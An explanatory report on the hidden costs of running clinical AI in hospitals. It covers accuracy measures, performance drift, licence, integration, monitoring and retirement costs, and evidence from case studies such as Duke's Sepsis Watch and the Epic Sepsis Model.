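# The hidden costs of clinical AI in hospitals: monitoring, performance drift and net benefit

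## Clinical AI in hospitals and why it needs upkeep

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and that hospitals use in patient care to predict, detect, prioritise or write. Most US hospitals now use it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimated from 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 survey that 81% used AI of some kind. About 70% used it to predict how inpatients would fare, 55% to help interpret medical images and 73% to draft notes from recorded consultations.

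All of these tools need upkeep. Staff have to adapt them to the hospital, monitor their performance and fix them when it declines, and the purchase price doesn't cover this work.

### Three kinds of tool

Risk scores are the oldest kind of clinical AI. They use the electronic patient record to estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, die or develop sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure in response to infection. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its patient record software. It scores every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100, updating the score every 15 minutes. By August 2025, its second version was running in 731 hospitals, according to company figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

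Some imaging tools mark suspected findings on scans for the radiologist to look at, and others reorder the reading queue so that likely emergencies come first. Imaging tools make up most of the AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised as medical devices. In January 2026, Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 of them, nearly 80% of the FDA's list. The list had grown to about 1,450 devices by June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

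Other tools write text. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the 2025 survey, 34% of hospitals used related products to draft discharge summaries, and 42% used them to draft messages to patients. These tools are built on generative AI, and the FDA does not appear to have authorised any device built on that technology.

Risk scores and most imaging tools are used for questions that have a right answer, so a hospital can count their mistakes once it knows that answer. An AI-written clinical note can be accurate except for one sentence, so checking it takes other methods.

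### From patient data to a phone call

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a sepsis tool called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole route from data to treatment, so Sepsis Watch is a good case for following a single prediction.

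When a patient arrives, nurses enter the pulse, temperature and blood pressure in the electronic record, and laboratory results follow. Every five minutes a program copies the new entries into a separate database. Once an hour the model combines these entries with facts that do not change during the visit, such as past illnesses, and outputs a risk between 0 and 1.

Somebody has to decide how high that number must be before staff act on it. This cut-off is called the threshold, and Duke's team chose it partly based on workload. They judged that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check whether the threshold made sense.

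A patient above the threshold appears as a red card on a tablet that a rapid-response nurse carries. The nurse reviews the case and phones the emergency physician. The patient moves to the treatment list only if the physician independently confirms the need for treatment. The application then tracks whether the patient gets antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test on time. On an average day, about seven patients were at high risk and another 14 or so already met the criteria for sepsis.

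Patients benefit only if the steps before and after the model also work. The data feed can break while the model is fine. Nurses can stop responding if too many alerts are false, which was a concern at Duke because its earlier automated warnings had worn staff out and had not improved outcomes. The team therefore built two monitoring pages alongside the model, one to check that data were still arriving and another to show daily and weekly averages of the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring here means checking repeatedly after installation that a model still runs, performs and helps.

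### The accuracy measures, on one example

To judge whether an alert was right, a hospital needs a label, the confirmed answer for that case. Labelling is fairly simple for a broken bone, but for sepsis the hospital has to choose a definition, because no single test confirms the diagnosis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits under one definition, 2.0% under another and 1.2% under the third. Any accuracy figure for a sepsis model therefore depends on which definition was used to label the cases.

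The remaining measures are easiest to understand with a hypothetical example. A hospital has 20,000 admissions a year, 5% of them with sepsis, and uses a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 1,900 | 2,700 |
| No alert | 200 | 17,100 | 17,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Here it flags 800 of 1,000 and misses 200. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Here that is 17,100 of 19,000, and the other 1,900 are false alerts. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which here is 800 of 2,700, or about 30%. Staff would get roughly seven alerts a day, of which about two would be correct.

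Most alerts are false even though the model correctly classifies 90% of patients without sepsis, because those patients outnumber patients with sepsis by 19 to 1. Positive predictive value therefore depends on how common the condition is. If only 2.5% of admissions had sepsis, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would produce 400 true alerts and 1,950 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to 17%.

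Real sepsis models perform worse than the one in the example. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, where between 2.2% and 7.1% of visits involved sepsis. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of cases. Specificity then ranged from 83% to 96%, and positive predictive value from 13% to 26%. At Mass General Brigham, where clinicians did not see the scores, one threshold gave a sensitivity of 82.4%, close to the assumed figure. But it also flagged 19.3% of patients without sepsis, about twice the assumed rate, and only 11.4% of flagged patients had the condition. Clinicians would have had to assess nearly nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with between three and four in the example.

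Each of these figures applies to a particular threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alerts. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Epic model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four systems.

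AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it is of limited use to a hospital that has to pick a threshold. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, but its AUROC would have been the same.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. Among patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 10% risk, about one in ten goes on to have the condition. In the assumed hospital, the predicted risks of all 20,000 patients should add up to about 1,000 cases. If every prediction doubled, the total would be about twice the actual number of cases, but the AUROC would not change because the patients would stay in the same order. A score can also look like a percentage without being one. Dutta and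 colleagues point out that a score of 60 on the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### Why an unchanged model can get worse

A weighing scale becomes inaccurate because its parts wear. A technician can find the fault by putting a known weight on the scale, without a patient present, and can usually fix it on the spot.

If nobody alters a risk model, it will give the same score for the same inputs ten years from now. But the model relies on relationships between past patients' data and their outcomes, and those relationships hold only while the hospital resembles the one in the data. A hospital's laboratories, patients and treatments all change. Drift is a change over time in a model's data or surroundings that can alter its performance. Hospitals also have no fixed standard to test a model against. The closest substitute is a set of recent patients with reliable labels, which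 someone has to collect.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems degrade, distinguishes a sharp drop in performance from a slow decline that can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. The University of Pennsylvania's health system used an algorithm to predict which cancer patients were likely to die, so that it could remind their doctors to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life wishes. During the covid-19 pandemic, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at this task, which staff discovered through a routine check. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the episode, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt that conversation (*Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*).

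A clinical AI model's performance can decline over time, though it doesn't always. The Mass General Brigham team looked for a decline each week between March and August 2024, keeping the model's version and settings fixed, and found none. But less than six months is a short time for a hospital system to be in use, and the team had to monitor the model to find this out.

Moving a model to a new hospital changes its surroundings all at once, and the effect can be as large as years of drift. Epic reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests by outside researchers and found an AUROC of 0.65. This gap is the reason for local validation, which means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. Epic later rebuilt the model so that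 hospitals could tune it to their own past data, and the new version performed better than the original at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

Device regulation developed around equipment more like the scale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. That consistency is most of what a hospital wants from a scale, but a model's predictions can become wrong even when the model itself hasn't changed.

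### Where the idea of a hidden cost comes from

Software engineers call this kind of problem technical debt. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty programming to borrowing money, because a team gets its product sooner but then has to do extra work each time it changes the code. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, extended the comparison to AI. In the Google team's experience, a machine learning system is fairly quick and cheap to build and put into service, but difficult and expensive to maintain.

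They gave several reasons, and two of them apply to hospitals almost unchanged. One is that a model mixes its inputs together, so no input can change on its own, which they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a laboratory instrument has always read slightly high and a model has learned from its readings. Correcting the instrument improves the readings but may make the model's predictions worse. The laboratory has no reason to warn anyone, and may not know that the model exists.

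The other reason clinical AI needs upkeep is that the model is only a small part of the system. The Google group estimated that learning code might make up 5% or less of a mature system, while the rest moves data in and out. A hospital that buys a model still has to connect it to its own records and keep those connections working. Duke's team cited the Google work when it warned of maintenance costs, and put the staff time for Sepsis Watch at about 8,000 hours.

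The Google paper argues from experience and does not measure what maintenance costs. It concedes that technical debt provides no strict metric that a team could track over time. The paper was not written with hospitals in mind, and its examples are systems such as spam filters and online advertising, where a wrong prediction rarely hurts anyone.

In medicine, the phrase "hidden deployment cost" goes back to *Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care*, a two-page article by Morse, Bagley and Shah in *Nature Medicine* (2020). They argued that many algorithms would never reach clinical use, that the cost of deployment was an underappreciated reason, and that hospitals could estimate this cost early. *Machine Learning in Health Care*, a 2019 paper from Duke, had already reported that developing, validating and integrating a single tool to find patients at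 high risk of dialysis cost $220,000.

Morse and colleagues focused on getting a model into use, and the Google group mainly on what happens afterwards. A hospital pays for both stages, so the full cost of a tool is everything the hospital spends to install, run, check, repair and eventually retire it, including staff time as well as the vendor's bill. A hospital that has already installed a tool can't recover the installation cost, so only the later costs matter when it decides whether to keep using the tool.

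Estimates of the benefit need the same care. The 800 true alerts in the example do not mean 800 rescued patients, because doctors would have recognised many of those cases themselves. At the four health systems, the Epic model's correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Wong and colleagues did not study whether those hours saved lives. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, who co-wrote the 2020 article, raised the question of cost with KFF Health News: "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" The question for each tool is whether its benefit, as the hospital changes after installation, exceeds the full cost of keeping it.

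## What it costs to keep a clinical model in use

A hospital incurs the costs of a clinical model in roughly the order below. It pays some once for the whole organisation, however many models it runs. It pays others again for each new model, and some grow with the number of patients, notes or scans.

| Cost | Who usually bears it | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or usage fee | Hospital budget | Fixed per model under a flat licence; rises with use under metered pricing |
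| Integration | IT staff, with some vendor help | Fixed per hospital for shared data connections, then fixed per model |
| Local validation | Data analysts and clinicians | Fixed per model |
| Training | Trainers, and clinicians who give up the time | Fixed per model for the materials; rises with the number of users |
| Monitoring | Data and IT staff, a clinical lead | Fixed per hospital for the shared system, then fixed per model |
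| Labelling | Clinicians, and whoever chases them | Fixed per model, at every check |
| Investigation and repair | IT staff, clinicians, vendor | Per model, at unpredictable times |
| Revalidation after updates | Data analysts and clinicians | Fixed per model, at every update |
| Retirement | IT staff, managers, clinicians who change back | Fixed per model, once |

Contracts can change this split, but most of the rows are costs of people's time. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a review that found labour was the largest part of the cost of implementing computerised decision support in hospitals, a broader category than AI.

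### Fees, tokens and sessions

The fee is the most visible cost. Hospitals can buy a licence for a fixed period, pay for each use, or run a model on their own computers, according to *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026). Many will combine these options. Microsoft sells its ambient scribe, Dragon Copilot, by subscription, by use, and as a subscription with extra charges above an allowance.

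Flat licences are the easiest to budget for. In radiology, a licence for a single application costs roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, excluding deployment, according to Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2025) in *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox*. At those prices, a department with ten applications could pay €100,000 to €1 million a year in licences alone.

Under usage pricing, the vendor decides what counts as one unit. Language models usually bill by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Each charge is tiny, but the charges add up over thousands of patients. Unlike a kilowatt-hour, a token is not a standard unit. Natarajan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same Spanish text needed 1.57 times as many tokens as the English under one of OpenAI's tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and 1.33 times as many under another. A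 hospital that writes many of its documents in Spanish would therefore pay more for the same work, and its bill could change when the vendor switched tokenisers, even if the price per token stayed the same. Vendors also have their own rules for converting images into tokens.

Charging by the session can still make a hospital's bill hard to predict, because the vendor decides what counts as a session. Microsoft charges $0.25 for each AI-assisted session. An outpatient visit counts as one session, but a hospital stay may count as several. At that price, 100,000 outpatient visits cost $25,000, while the bill for 100,000 inpatient stays depends on how many sessions the vendor counts in each. Bills are even harder to predict for tools that call several models to complete one task, because the vendor also decides how to group those calls. Natarajan and colleagues advise hospitals to specify in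 the contract how the vendor's billing unit converts into a unit the hospital uses for budgeting, and to require notice when the price or the billing unit changes.

Hospitals can reduce a metered bill by sending several questions about a clinical note in one request. In a 2024 cost simulation by Klang and colleagues, which Natarajan and colleagues cite, a note counted as 450 tokens and a question as 10. Extracting 50 facts with separate requests means sending the note 50 times, for a total of 23,000 input tokens. Sending the note once with all 50 questions takes 950, about 24 times fewer. Klang's team found that the overall cost fell by up to 17-fold, probably less than 24 because hospitals also pay for the answers, which batching does not shorten. Part of the saving is offset by the staff time needed to build the batched version and check that the answers are as good as before.

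Running a model locally replaces the metered fee with spending on salaries and hardware. Burns and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) studied the cost of using generative AI for billing work in a large health system. According to Natarajan and colleagues, salaries there exceeded $100,000 a year and the servers cost more than $200,000. Assuming the servers last five years, the hardware costs about $40,000 a year, well under half the cost of salaries. Neither amount changes much with the number of documents until the servers reach capacity. Local hosting therefore suits hospitals that would use the model heavily, but many small hospitals can't afford the initial outlay.

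Some agreements let the vendor use a hospital's clinical records commercially, for instance to train new products. The hospital may pay less as a result, but it gives the vendor something valuable and often gets no share of the profits.

### Getting the tool into use

Integration means connecting the model to the hospital's records and putting its output where staff will see it. Duke, which built most of Sepsis Watch itself, put 8,000 staff hours into the system. A bought tool should take less time, though how much less depends partly on who connects it.

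In a 2026 study of ambient scribes in one region of England, Cresswell and colleagues found that where the scribe was part of the electronic record, staff first had to standardise and test note templates. A standalone scribe was quicker to start, but clinicians then had to copy its text into the record by hand. As Wang and Wang point out, the system's design determined where the hidden work fell. A hospital that skips integration spares its IT department a one-off job but gives clinicians a small extra task with every patient, which may well cost more eventually.

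Local validation can also take a lot of computing. KFF Health News reported that when researchers at Yale compared six early warning systems, which alert staff when patients are likely to deteriorate, the analysis occupied a supercomputer for several days. The comparison was worth making because the systems differed hugely in performance, but few hospitals could repeat it.

Stanford Health Care has published the most detailed account of the work involved in checking a model locally. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models, one from Epic and one of Stanford's own. Both predict which patients are likely to die within about a year, so that clinicians can talk with them about the care they want. The audit covered primary care, cancer inpatients and general hospital medicine. The team tested whether the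 models were accurate and well calibrated, overall and for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups.

This audit took 145 hours in primary care, 111 in hospital medicine and 88 in inpatient oncology, or 344 in all. About a third of that time went to writing and rewriting code and presentations. KFF Health News reported that the audit took 115 hours for two models, but 115 is the average for one clinical setting. Lu and colleagues estimated that a repeat would average 75 hours per setting, or 224 for all three. At an assumed $100 an hour, staff time would cost about $34,000 for the first audit and about $22,000 for a repeat.

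Much of the time went on getting labels. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within the next one or two years, and counted a "no" as a positive label. In primary care, getting labels took 60 of the 145 hours, but the doctors spent only about six of those answering. The auditors spent 25 hours asking for answers and another 26 arranging chocolates as an incentive to reply. Each setting's audit took eight to ten months, partly because everyone involved had other work and partly because the team had to wait for replies.

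These figures are probably low for most hospitals. Stanford already kept its patient data in a standard research format and had staff who could extract Epic's predictions. The labels were also a cheap substitute, since they show whether a model agrees with doctors' expectations rather than whether it predicts deaths. Earlier studies had found that doctors' answers to this question varied widely in accuracy.

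Training and user support are easier to overlook because they rarely have their own budget line. One academic health system offered an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user. But a ten-person team handled the technical set-up, training, user support and troubleshooting, according to a 2026 account by Wright and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, which Natarajan and colleagues cite. If all ten worked on the scribe full time at an assumed cost of $120,000 each per year, the team would cost $1.2 million a year, or up to $500 per clinician with access.

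### Monitoring, repair and updates

Monitoring costs more than the dashboard because someone has to act on what it shows. UW Health in Wisconsin monitored its ambient scribe with dashboards, a weekly review and an oversight group drawn from several departments. Staff also tracked which clinicians were using their licences. After a change to a note template, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff caught the fall through the review, then redesigned the template, retrained the clinicians concerned and changed how they introduced new users to the tool. Vendor employees helped write the report on this work, and Wang and Wang warn against expecting a fall of that size elsewhere. But the sequence gives a fair picture of what a repair involves, and three of the steps needed people outside the data team.

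According to the same review, if a hospital files monitoring under general IT overhead, nobody can tell whether the staff have time for it or are dropping other work to do it. Only a few radiology departments have appointed a clinical lead for AI with protected time for the role, according to *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the World Federation of Pediatric Imaging. A hospital without its own data engineers has to rely on the vendor, which can raise costs and leaves the hospital less able to question the vendor's account of a problem.

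Experts who spoke to KFF Health News suggested using AI to monitor AI, with a person watching both. This might reduce the hours spent on each check, but they acknowledged it would cost hospitals more, since the second system would need upkeep too.

Who pays for a repair depends on the fault. Hospital staff can fix a broken data feed or a bad template themselves. If the fault is inside a vendor's model, staff usually can't retrain it, so the hospital pays to investigate and then waits for the vendor. The contract determines whether the repair is free and how soon it comes.

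A hospital has to repeat part of the cycle after an update, even when nothing has gone wrong. A hospital that moves from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model to the second has to set the threshold again and measure how many cases the new version detects. If a vendor updated a model twice a year and the hospital repeated a check the size of Stanford's each time, at 75 hours a check, it would spend 150 hours a year on one model in one clinical setting. It could do a smaller check after a minor update, but someone has to know enough about the update to judge whether it is minor.

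### Retiring a tool

Wang and Wang looked for hospitals that had permanently shut down AI tools for documentation, scheduling, information and similar work. They found one well-described case, an information chatbot at a government hospital in South-East Asia. Yeow and colleagues, who followed the chatbot in a 2026 study, described how the work of running it was spread across the hospital. Departments uploaded and updated its content on top of their existing duties. An implementation team handled approvals, training and publicity, and moved unused licences to people who might use them. The hospital paid for the licences, secure hosting and technical support.

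The chatbot went live across the hospital in December 2023. Few people used it, and it overlapped with other systems, so the innovation team reviewed its costs and benefits and recommended moving users back to those systems. Management agreed, and the hospital closed the chatbot in February 2025.

The shorter a tool's life, the higher its one-off costs are per year of use. The $220,000 cost of Duke's dialysis tool works out at $44,000 a year if the tool lasts five years. If the tool lasted only 14 months, the cost would be nearly $190,000 a year.

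Closing a tool also creates work. When an AI tool that read chest X-rays was withdrawn from several NHS sites, Packer and colleagues surveyed the staff, who described a logistical burden. Only 21.4% of those approached replied, and people who had found the withdrawal troublesome may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that the burden existed than of how common it was. Neither this study nor the chatbot study estimated the cost of closing a tool. A US health system that reported ten deployments and two retirements did not record the resources these used.

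Hospitals stop using many tools for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reported that US health systems were dropping tools that patients had ignored or that Epic had made redundant. His examples included a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall cameras at Renown. A hospital that monitors only a model's accuracy would not anticipate either problem.

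A hospital can plan for a model's retirement most cheaply before signing the contract, while it can still choose another vendor. Wang and Wang suggest agreeing at that stage on the format for returning the hospital's data, its right to end the contract, how long it must keep records, what staff will use instead, and a budget for the changeover. Natarajan and colleagues add that hospitals should design their workflows so that they can swap tools. Otherwise, the cost of switching may tie a hospital to its vendor even after a better or cheaper product appears.

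### Adding up the costs

The three kinds of cost add up to a simple annual sum:

**Annual cost = H + (m × K) + (u × N)**

H is what the hospital spends each year on AI as a whole, m is the number of models, K is the average yearly cost of one model, u is the cost per patient and N is the number of patients. Each one-off cost, such as integration or retirement, is divided by the number of years the hospital expects to use what it paid for, then added to H or K.

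Dividing the sum by N gives the cost per patient. The usage part stays at u whatever the hospital's size, but the other two parts shrink as N grows. The table compares the hospital of 20,000 admissions from the earlier example with one a tenth of its size. All the table's figures are assumed.

| | Larger hospital | Smaller hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions a year (N) | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Hospital-wide costs (H) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
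| Five models at $50,000 each (m × K) | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Use at $2 per admission (u × N) | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Annual cost | $490,000 | $454,000 |
| Cost per admission | $24.50 | $227 |

The smaller hospital pays about nine times as much per admission for the same five models. If the vendor waived the usage fee, the hospital would save only $2 of the $227.

In practice the gap would be narrower, because a small hospital can manage with a smaller committee and vendors may charge it less for a licence. But a data connection takes about the same work for 2,000 patients' records as for 20,000. The number of labelled cases needed for a check depends on how precise the result must be, and hardly at all on the hospital's size, so a small hospital takes longer to collect them.

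*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* simulated five years of use at a cost of €300,000 in the first year and €100,000 in each later year, even as adoption and the projected benefit kept growing. A hospital with half as many patients would pay about the same for perhaps half the benefit. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that the economic case for imaging AI is strongest where volumes are high and the price is fixed. Nievelstein and colleagues expect AI to lose money in children's imaging because children have fewer scans.

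A small hospital can cut its costs by running fewer models or by skipping the checks, though skipping them saves money only until a model goes wrong. Wang and Wang propose that several hospitals could instead share a regional platform that hosts and monitors their models, which would spread H across them. They caution that this moves the work to an organisation whose capacity researchers have rarely measured.

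Large hospital systems have a different difficulty, which is the number of models they have to maintain. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models* reports that Mayo has had to create new oversight roles as its AI work has grown. If Mayo used all 500 models and checked each for 75 hours a year in one clinical setting, the checks would take 37,500 hours a year, or about 21 full-time staff (assuming 1,800 hours a year each). In August 2026 Mayo's chief AI officer reported that maintenance costs for clinical AI were "far higher" than expected (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*). This is one executive's judgement and not a measurement, but few organisations have as much experience of running these tools.

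### Hours, wages and cash

The figures above are a mix of hours, salaries and invoices, so adding them together would be a mistake. Wang and Wang sort the evidence into three levels. The first is observed work, where a study shows someone doing a task, such as correcting a draft or updating a template. The second is labour value, the time the task takes multiplied by the wage. The third is cash, the money that actually leaves the hospital's budget or stays in it.

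A language model that drafts nursing handover notes in three Taiwanese hospitals shows how the levels differ. Nurses had to check, correct and confirm each draft, which is observed work. The study estimated that the tool still saved between 474 and 981 hours a month across the three hospitals and calculated what those hours were worth in wages, which is labour value. Running the model cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month, which is cash. On these figures, the hospitals paid about $2 to $5 for each hour saved, far less than a nurse's hourly wage in most countries.

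But the hospitals spent the roughly $2,000 and got staff hours in return. Their budgets improve only if those hours reduce overtime, let them employ fewer staff or let them treat more patients. If the model only gives each nurse a few spare minutes per shift, the hospital's spending rises by the cost of the model. Those minutes may still be worthwhile for nurses and their patients, but the study rightly does not count the labour value as a budget saving.

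When an analyst already on the payroll works 75 hours on an audit, the hospital's spending does not change, but the analyst has 75 fewer hours for other work. Spending rises once the hospital has to hire another analyst, which is why maintenance can seem almost free for a first model but not for a tenth.

All 12 deployments that Wang and Wang examined in detail provided evidence of observed work. Only the Taiwanese study estimated the value of labour. That study and the chatbot study were the only ones with any evidence on cash, and in both it was partial.

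Studies stay at the first level partly because observed work is the easiest to record. A researcher can interview staff or count the corrections in a set of notes, but needs a stopwatch or detailed computer logs to time the corrections. Cash is harder still to measure, because it is spread over several departments' salaries and over servers that also run other software, and hospitals rarely separate out AI's share. Most researchers also set out to test whether a tool works and never collect financial data. Only about 1% of 1,879 studies of AI in radiology put numbers on economic outcomes, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*.

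Nievelstein and colleagues know of no published analysis that covers the costs at every stage of a tool's life. The nearest they found was an estimate of $1.7 million over five years for an imaging platform with four tools, or $425,000 per tool. The estimate included labour and the annual service fee, and the study projected a positive return for the hospital. Hall (2024) reports in *AI Radiology ROI Calculator Study Projects 451 Percent ROI Over Five Years* that the figure is a projection from a spreadsheet calculator for Calantic, an imaging platform sold by Bayer, and that the study's lead author worked for Bayer.

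Hall gives a projected cost of $1,780,480 for 14 applications, or about $127,000 each, which is less than a third of the per-tool figure that Nievelstein and colleagues quote. The projected revenue was $3,560,959, and the study reported a return of 451%. The projected cost and revenue alone give a return of 100%, so the higher figure must come from other inputs or a different formula.

The calculator also left out false positives and false negatives. This probably makes the return look better than it is, since each false alarm takes up a radiologist's time and may lead to another scan. Much of the projected return came from treating more patients. The calculator projected that over five years the platform would find 470 additional brain haemorrhages and 196 additional blockages of large blood vessels, leading to 431 more hospital admissions for stroke. Some of those patients might benefit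 greatly. But the hospital's revenue from these admissions is a cost to insurers, so a positive return for the hospital does not mean that the platform saves the health system money.

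## How a model's performance changes after installation

Monitoring and repair are worth their cost only if a model's performance changes. This can happen because the hospital's patients come to differ from those in the training data, because a laboratory, scanner or other system that supplies data to the model changes, or because the vendor updates the model.

### Three statistical changes

Statisticians write X for a model's inputs, such as age, temperature and blood results, and Y for the outcome it predicts, such as sepsis. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs among a hospital's patients. P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is how likely the outcome is for a patient with particular inputs. A risk model estimates this probability. Drift in the data means that at least one of the three differs between earlier and later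 patients.

Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease in a patient's speech. Its developers trained it on native English speakers from one region. When doctors use it nationally, it wrongly flags healthy people with other accents and dialects.

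Covariate drift usually makes a model worse when kinds of patient who were rare in its training data become common, because the model tends to be least reliable for them. If the model had the right relation between inputs and outcome for every kind of patient, a new mix of patients would not make its predictions wrong.

A change in P(Y), called target drift or label shift, means that the condition becomes more or less common. During an outbreak, for example, hospitals will use a model for diagnosing pneumonia on a population with far more pneumonia than before.

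Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the same inputs. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, so a model built before doctors widely prescribed them will overestimate the risk of many patients today. Treating the patients a model flags can have the same effect, and can also hide the model's errors. If a new guideline lowers the blood sugar level at which doctors diagnose diabetes, some patients will now be diagnosed on test results that used to fall below the threshold.

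### What happens when sepsis becomes rarer

The effect of a change in P(Y) can be calculated exactly if sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

**Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The hypothetical hospital from earlier has a sepsis model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At 5% prevalence, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.040 ÷ (0.040 + 0.095), or about 30%. At 2.5% prevalence, it is 0.020 ÷ (0.020 + 0.0975), or 17%.

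| | 5% have sepsis | 2.5% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 500 |
| True alerts | 800 | 400 |
| False alerts | 1,900 | 1,950 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 17% |
| Alerts for each true case | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The number of true alerts halves, but the total number staff have to deal with falls by only 13%, from 2,700 to 2,350. Most of the work already came from false alerts, and their number rises slightly.

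The predicted risks also become too high. Across the hospital, the odds of sepsis fall by roughly half, from 1:19 to 1:39. If the model's inputs are distributed as before among patients with sepsis and among patients without it, every patient's odds fall by the same factor. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of about 5%. The AUROC does not change. This kind of drift is fairly easy to correct, because an analyst who knows the new prevalence can rescale the predictions without retraining the model.

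Real changes are rarely this simple. A hospital might halve its sepsis rate by preventing the most obvious cases, which would leave cases that are harder to detect and lower the model's sensitivity as well. The recorded rate can also change when patients have not, for instance if the hospital adopts a different definition of sepsis. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that documented sepsis rose measurably because hospitals were reimbursed differently for it than for other causes of death.

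### Two models in the pandemic

A University of Pennsylvania algorithm estimates a cancer patient's chance of dying within 180 days. If the estimate is 10% or more, it prompts the patient's doctor to consider a conversation about future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied the algorithm's predictions for 237,336 in-person and telemedicine appointments at 18 clinics between January 2019 and December 2020.

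The share of appointments that the algorithm flagged as high-risk fell by 6.8 points, from 35.0% before the pandemic to 28.2% between June and December 2020. This is the closest figure in the study to the 7-point decline that KFF Health News reported, but it does not measure accuracy.

The loss of accuracy was larger. Sensitivity fell from 58.8% to 42.3%, so of every 100 patients who died within 180 days, the algorithm flagged about 59 before the pandemic and 42 in the pandemic's later months. These figures use each patient's first appointment in the period. When the researchers picked an appointment at random instead, sensitivity fell less, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

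The patients were no healthier than before, with similar ages, other illnesses, test results and overall death rate, but they were having fewer blood tests. The share of appointments with no preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the algorithm gave those appointments an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the rest. Some patients without tests were probably at lower risk anyway, but the algorithm may have scored others as low-risk because nobody had measured the signs of their decline.

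Missing tests explain only part of the fall in average predicted risk, from 13.2% to 11.0%. If the share of appointments without tests had stayed at 17.7%, and the average risks with and without tests had matched those in the later period, the overall average would have been about 11.8%. On this rough calculation, the extra missing tests account for a little over a third of the fall. Parikh and colleagues suspect that telemedicine, which grew from almost no appointments to 26.4%, also contributed. They could not rule out unmeasured changes, such as how advanced the patients' cancers were.

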